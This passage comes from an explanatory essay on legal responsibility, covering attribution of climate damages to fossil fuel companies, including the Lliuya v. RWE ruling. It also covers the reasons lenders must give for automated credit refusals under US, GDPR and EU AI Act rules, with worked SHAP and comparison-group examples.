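| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 companies in the data | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

These figures measure amounts of loss, so they don't require degrees of causation. They also largely avoid the disagreements between scores that arise in elections. The five separate losses add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five companies together gives a loss of about $9 trillion. Damage rises almost in a straight line with emissions, at about $834 billion for each percentage point of the total since 1850, so it makes little difference which company we remove first.

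Other choices, such as the start date, matter more. For an emitter with 5% of the world's emissions, the loss is $4.2 trillion if we count from 1850. It falls to $3.3 trillion if we count from 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if we count from 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin say that courts, not scientists, must choose the date.

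The totals also include emissions from customers who burned the companies' fuel. A power station and the company that sold it coal can both pass the but-for test for the same tonne of carbon dioxide, so a court that held both liable for their full amounts would charge for that tonne twice. The calculation also holds the rest of the oil trade fixed. If Chevron had never drilled, its rivals might have sold more oil, much as Billy's rock would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Holding the rivals' output fixed resembles using a witness and is a reasonable way to isolate what Chevron's oil did, but it doesn't establish how much cooler the world would have been without Chevron.

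Damage from a single event is less certain than the total. For the American heatwave of 2012, Callahan and Mankin attribute $28.8 billion in losses to Chevron, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the estimate is $2.8 billion, but the range is from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. These estimates apply an average relationship between heat and growth to a particular place, so a town suing over its own costs would need local evidence too. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the economic benefits of fossil fuels, which a court might want to consider.

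### A share of a flood defence

The Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya feared a flood from a glacial lake that was filling with meltwater above his home town, Huaraz. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that he asked a German court to make the energy company RWE pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, because RWE had produced 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. His claim came to about €17,000, which implies a total cost of roughly €4.5 million.

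In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that such a claim could succeed in principle. According to the court's press release, translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the judge said that an emitter might have to bear protection costs in proportion to its share of emissions. RWE argued that its share was too small to matter, but the court held that the share must be compared with those of other emitters and was substantial by that standard. The court also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that a permit to run a power station does not oblige other people to tolerate the damage.

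Lliuya still lost, because German law also required a serious and imminent threat to his property. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within thirty years at 1%. His lawyers wanted to multiply this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the risk would still be below 5%, which was too low. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) notes that the court therefore saw no reason to investigate the rest of the case, so it never tested whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger.

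The court thus applied a proportional rule to the contribution and a threshold to the risk. It rejected the claim because the harm was too unlikely, though it did not treat the small share of the cause as a bar. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) reports that the court did not regard Lliuya's suing for such a small share as an abuse of his rights. Proportional claims can be expensive, however. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts court and expert costs at about €800,000, which is 47 times what Lliuya was asking for. A precedent could justify the expense, but no court could hear a separate case like this for every emitter and every house.

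New York tried to avoid separate cases with a law that required large fossil fuel producers to pay $75 billion into a fund for climate damage. The law divided this total among them according to their emissions, so if they accounted for half of the world's emissions, a company with 1% of the world total would pay 2% of the fund. Lliuya's claim against RWE was instead based on the company's 0.38% share of the world's industrial emissions, which would have left him with the other 99.62% of the cost unless he sued other emitters.

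A federal judge struck the law down on 31 August 2026. The judge ruled that New York was seeking damages for conduct almost everywhere on Earth, in an area that federal law governs (Levy, 2026, *New York's plan to charge fossil-fuel producers $75B for climate change damages*). The legal battle may continue (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*).

No climate lawsuit anywhere had led to liability damages by May 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (Yoder, July 2026) described scores of American cases moving slowly towards trial, including one over a death in a heatwave. *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability* (Merner, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court heard arguments in another case, *Suncor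 v. Boulder County*, in early October. The main issue is whether federal law prevents local governments from suing oil companies under state law. If it does, those suits will fail even if scientists can calculate each company's share precisely.

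## Reasons given for automated decisions

When a program refuses someone a loan or a phone contract, the law often entitles them to an explanation, even if they have no loss that a court could compensate. American credit law requires a short list of reasons, while European law requires an account of how the program used the person's data. Neither requires a numerical score for each input, but a lender needs some way to rank the inputs before it can write a short list.

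### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act, also requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it isn't enough to say the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards.

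The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", even if the applicant can't see why a factor, such as the age of a car, should matter. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If an application passes a credit-scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the same factors also counted towards the score.

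These rules give a sensible result for Alice. The original Old Boys' Club Bank refuses all women automatically, so it would have to name her gender and admit to breaking the Act. It couldn't name her credit, which it never checked. Her gender is also what the definition of an actual cause identifies. A bank that took its reasons from Shapley values would name both her gender and her credit, because those values attribute half of the refusal to each.

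The notice is a binary explanation, since each factor is either listed or not. But choosing the "principal" reasons requires ranking them, and according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

### Cutting a ranking down to a list

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. It may also use any method with substantially similar results. For a simple points system, these shortfalls are the interventional SHAP scores with the sign reversed, as long as both use the same comparison group.

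The two methods can produce quite different lists. Suppose a bank requires 200 points and refuses Erin, who has 170.

| Factor | Erin's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 5 | 75 | **25** |
| Debts | 40 | 52 | **12** | 50 | 10 |
| Income | 35 | 37 | 2 | 50 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 28 | 8 | 22 | 2 |
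| Time in job | 15 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 12 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 235 | 65 |

When Erin is compared with applicants who barely got a loan, the four main reasons for her denial are her debts, length of residence, payment history and time in her job. When she is compared with all applicants, they are her payment history, income, debts and recent credit applications. If the bank gave only the top two reasons, the two lists would have none in common. The first comparison seems more useful to Erin because it shows how she differed from those who barely got a loan, but the commentary accepts both.

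Any such list also leaves out the sizes of the shortfalls. Under the second method, Erin's shortfall on payment history was more than three times her shortfall on recent credit applications, but the list would give both as reasons without showing the difference. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary lets it write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". That is easy to interpret, but an applicant who reads "number of accounts" may not know whether to open accounts or close them.

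A list of factors can't show how they combine. Dan's bank refused him because he was an existing customer with a bad repayment record. Being an existing customer counted against him only because of that record, and a list naming both factors wouldn't show this.

Short lists suit models with a few important factors better than models with hundreds. If the four largest shortfalls make up only a tenth of the total, a list of those four can be accurate and still leave out most of the shortfall. The commentary says that a lender may not omit a principal reason, but this rule helps little when no factor stands out.

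The result also depends on how the lender divides the data into factors. Suppose the bank splits Erin's debts into three factors, each 4 points below the average for people who just passed. Her debts then fall from first place to a three-way tie for third, although her finances and total score are unchanged. The lender could prevent this by grouping related factors before ranking them.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who use a credit score in refusing credit to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The commentary says that disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. The factors explain the credit score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision.

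### Guidance on complex models

The CFPB used to offer guidance on applying these rules to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) made clear that lenders who based decisions on complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. In a second circular, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the regulation's sample checklist if its reasons did not accurately describe the decision. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reports an example from this guidance. A lender that reduced someone's credit limit because of their spending would have to describe the behaviour that led to the cut, and could not just write "purchasing history".

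The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The law firm Hudson Cook, in *Sharpen Your Edge Highlights from the Data Edge*, advises that the notice requirements "remain fully intact" and that models that cannot produce understandable reasons still create serious compliance problems.

The commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a lender can't tick a box that doesn't apply. The circular's withdrawal matters more for how detailed an accurate reason must be. A lender that writes "purchasing history" can now cite the commentary's acceptance of "length of residence", with no circular to contradict it.

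Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. This gives applicants more to check than a list of four reasons, but without a ranking they may not know which mistakes matter.

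### Meaningful information in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who are subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, the information it gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

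An Austrian court asked what the company had to disclose. Its expert recommended giving the woman her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. These disclosures would have been much closer to a full set of scores for the factors than to an American list of reasons.

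The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the company's real assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her, it must explain the difference.

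The Court of Justice also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this kind of "what if" explanation. The Austrian court had asked whether the company must disclose how much each input influenced the rating. The Court of Justice did not make this a general requirement, so a company can comply without giving a score for each input.

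Companies often resist explaining their models because the details are trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied access to information when disclosing it would reveal a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The company must instead give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An official who has seen the real calculation could also check it against the explanation the company gave the person.

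The GDPR right can apply even when the credit-rating company does not make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness are classed as high-risk. The organisation must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's "main elements". Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help someone refused credit by a bank employee who relied on a program's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and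 only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so this postponement would not by itself change its date. However, the rules to be postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a delay could make it unclear who can use the right in the meantime.

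### Three answers for Alice

The original Old Boys' Club Bank could explain its refusal to Alice in three ways. If half the applicants are men and half of each gender have good credit, a quarter of applicants get a loan. SHAP therefore divides a difference of 0.25 between her traits.

| Type of answer | What Alice would receive |
|---|---|
| List of reasons | gender |
| Set of SHAP scores | gender −0.125, credit −0.125 |
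| What would have changed the result | being a man with good credit |

If Alice wants to contest the decision, the list is the most useful answer because it shows that the bank refused her solely on an unlawful ground. With the SHAP scores, the bank could argue that her credit was equally responsible. The third answer is true, but it also mentions her credit and doesn't show that the bank never looked at her file.

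Someone contesting a mistake in their data needs different information. If the bank overstated Erin's debts, she wants to know whether the correct figure would have given her the missing 30 points. She can learn this from a "what would have changed it" statement. A list can show that her debts counted against her, but not whether correcting the figure would have been enough. If the mistake concerned the factor ranked fifth, the list might not include that factor.

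The same kind of statement is usually best for someone who wants to change their situation. If Erin learns that she would have got the loan with debts $3,000 lower, she has a definite target for as long as the bank keeps its current rule. SHAP scores are a poor substitute, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these scores can be no better than guessing for predicting the effect of a change. Alice might see that her credit was given half of the blame, spend a year improving it, and be refused again. The list of one reason would correctly suggest trying another bank.

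Proving discrimination is harder, because changing only Alice's gender would not reverse the refusal. An honest list would reveal the discrimination, but a bank that discriminates has a strong incentive to falsify the list. Comparing many applicants is more reliable. Half of the men who apply to this bank get a loan and none of the women do, which is strong evidence of discrimination even without seeing the bank's rules.

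Such comparisons matter even more when a model does not use gender directly. All three answers describe the inputs the model uses, so none would mention gender, but other inputs can act as proxies for a protected trait. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can do this. An accurate notice might then give "employment record" as the reason, and the applicant could not tell from that notice alone whether the use of employment records disadvantaged women as a group.

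The main legal tool for such cases in American lending has become weaker. Disparate impact analysis uses statistics to find policies that harm a protected group, even if the lender did not intend them to. Individual notices can't do this, however accurate they are. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact analysis under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) set 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in court in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Hudson Cook says that some organisations have reduced or paused their own testing for disparate impact.

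### Conflicting scores

An applicant usually sees the results of only one method, although another might have ranked different inputs first. At the bank with exceptions, SHAP ranks Alice's credit above her gender, but her gender comes first if we hold "check failed" at "no". Methods also disagree on trained models, including the digit-recognising network for which Marques-Silva and colleagues' rankings were unrelated to SHAP's.

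Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. Each of Erin's two lists correctly describes how she compares with a particular group. The disagreement between training runs that Caraker and colleagues identified is harder to defend. A bank that retrained its model overnight could give an applicant a different main reason, even if the decision and her data stayed the same. Averaging over many models would make the reasons more stable, but American law requires the factors that the lender's system actually scored, and an average over models the lender never used might not describe them.

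### Choosing the comparison group

A lender that can choose its method can pick one that gives the results it prefers. The table shows, for several comparison groups, Alice's SHAP scores at the bank with exceptions. Each score measures how much a trait lowered her chance of a loan compared with the group's average. Half of the people in each of the first four groups have good credit.

| Comparison group | Gender | Credit | Gender's share of the total |
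|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0 | 0.090 | 0% |
| One man for every nine women | 0.021 | 0.107 | 17% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.107 | 0.174 | 38% |
| Men only | 0.214 | 0.259 | 45% |
| Men with bad credit | 0.045 | 0 | 100% |

The bank's rules and Alice's application are the same in every row. If the bank compares her only with other women, her gender gets no blame, because everyone in the group shares it. The bank could present this as a fair comparison with similar applicants. If it compares her with men who also have bad credit, her gender gets all the blame, because everyone in that group shares her bad credit.

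The last comparison gives gender a score of only 0.045, even though it isolates gender and so seems the natural choice for investigating discrimination. The score is low because men with bad credit also rarely get loans from this bank. An investigator who looked only at that score could conclude that gender hardly mattered. The difference is clearer in the loan rates, which are about 47% for men and 9% for women.

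A lender can also manipulate the scores by changing the model. In Biradar and colleagues' test, for example, a classifier relied on race but its SHAP scores did not show it. Choosing a convenient comparison group is easier, because the lender doesn't have to change its model and every score it reports is calculated correctly.

Statements about what would have changed a decision can be similarly selective. Suppose a bank would have approved a woman if she had earned $10,000 more, or if she had been a man with the same salary. The bank could truthfully mention only the salary. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring lenders to report every single change that would have reversed the decision, including changes to protected traits.

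For scores, a regulator could require lenders to fix the comparison group before they know who has applied, and to disclose it with the results. Regulators with access to the model could also repeat the calculation for several groups. If gender's share varied from 0% to 100%, as it does for Alice, they would know not to rely on any single figure.
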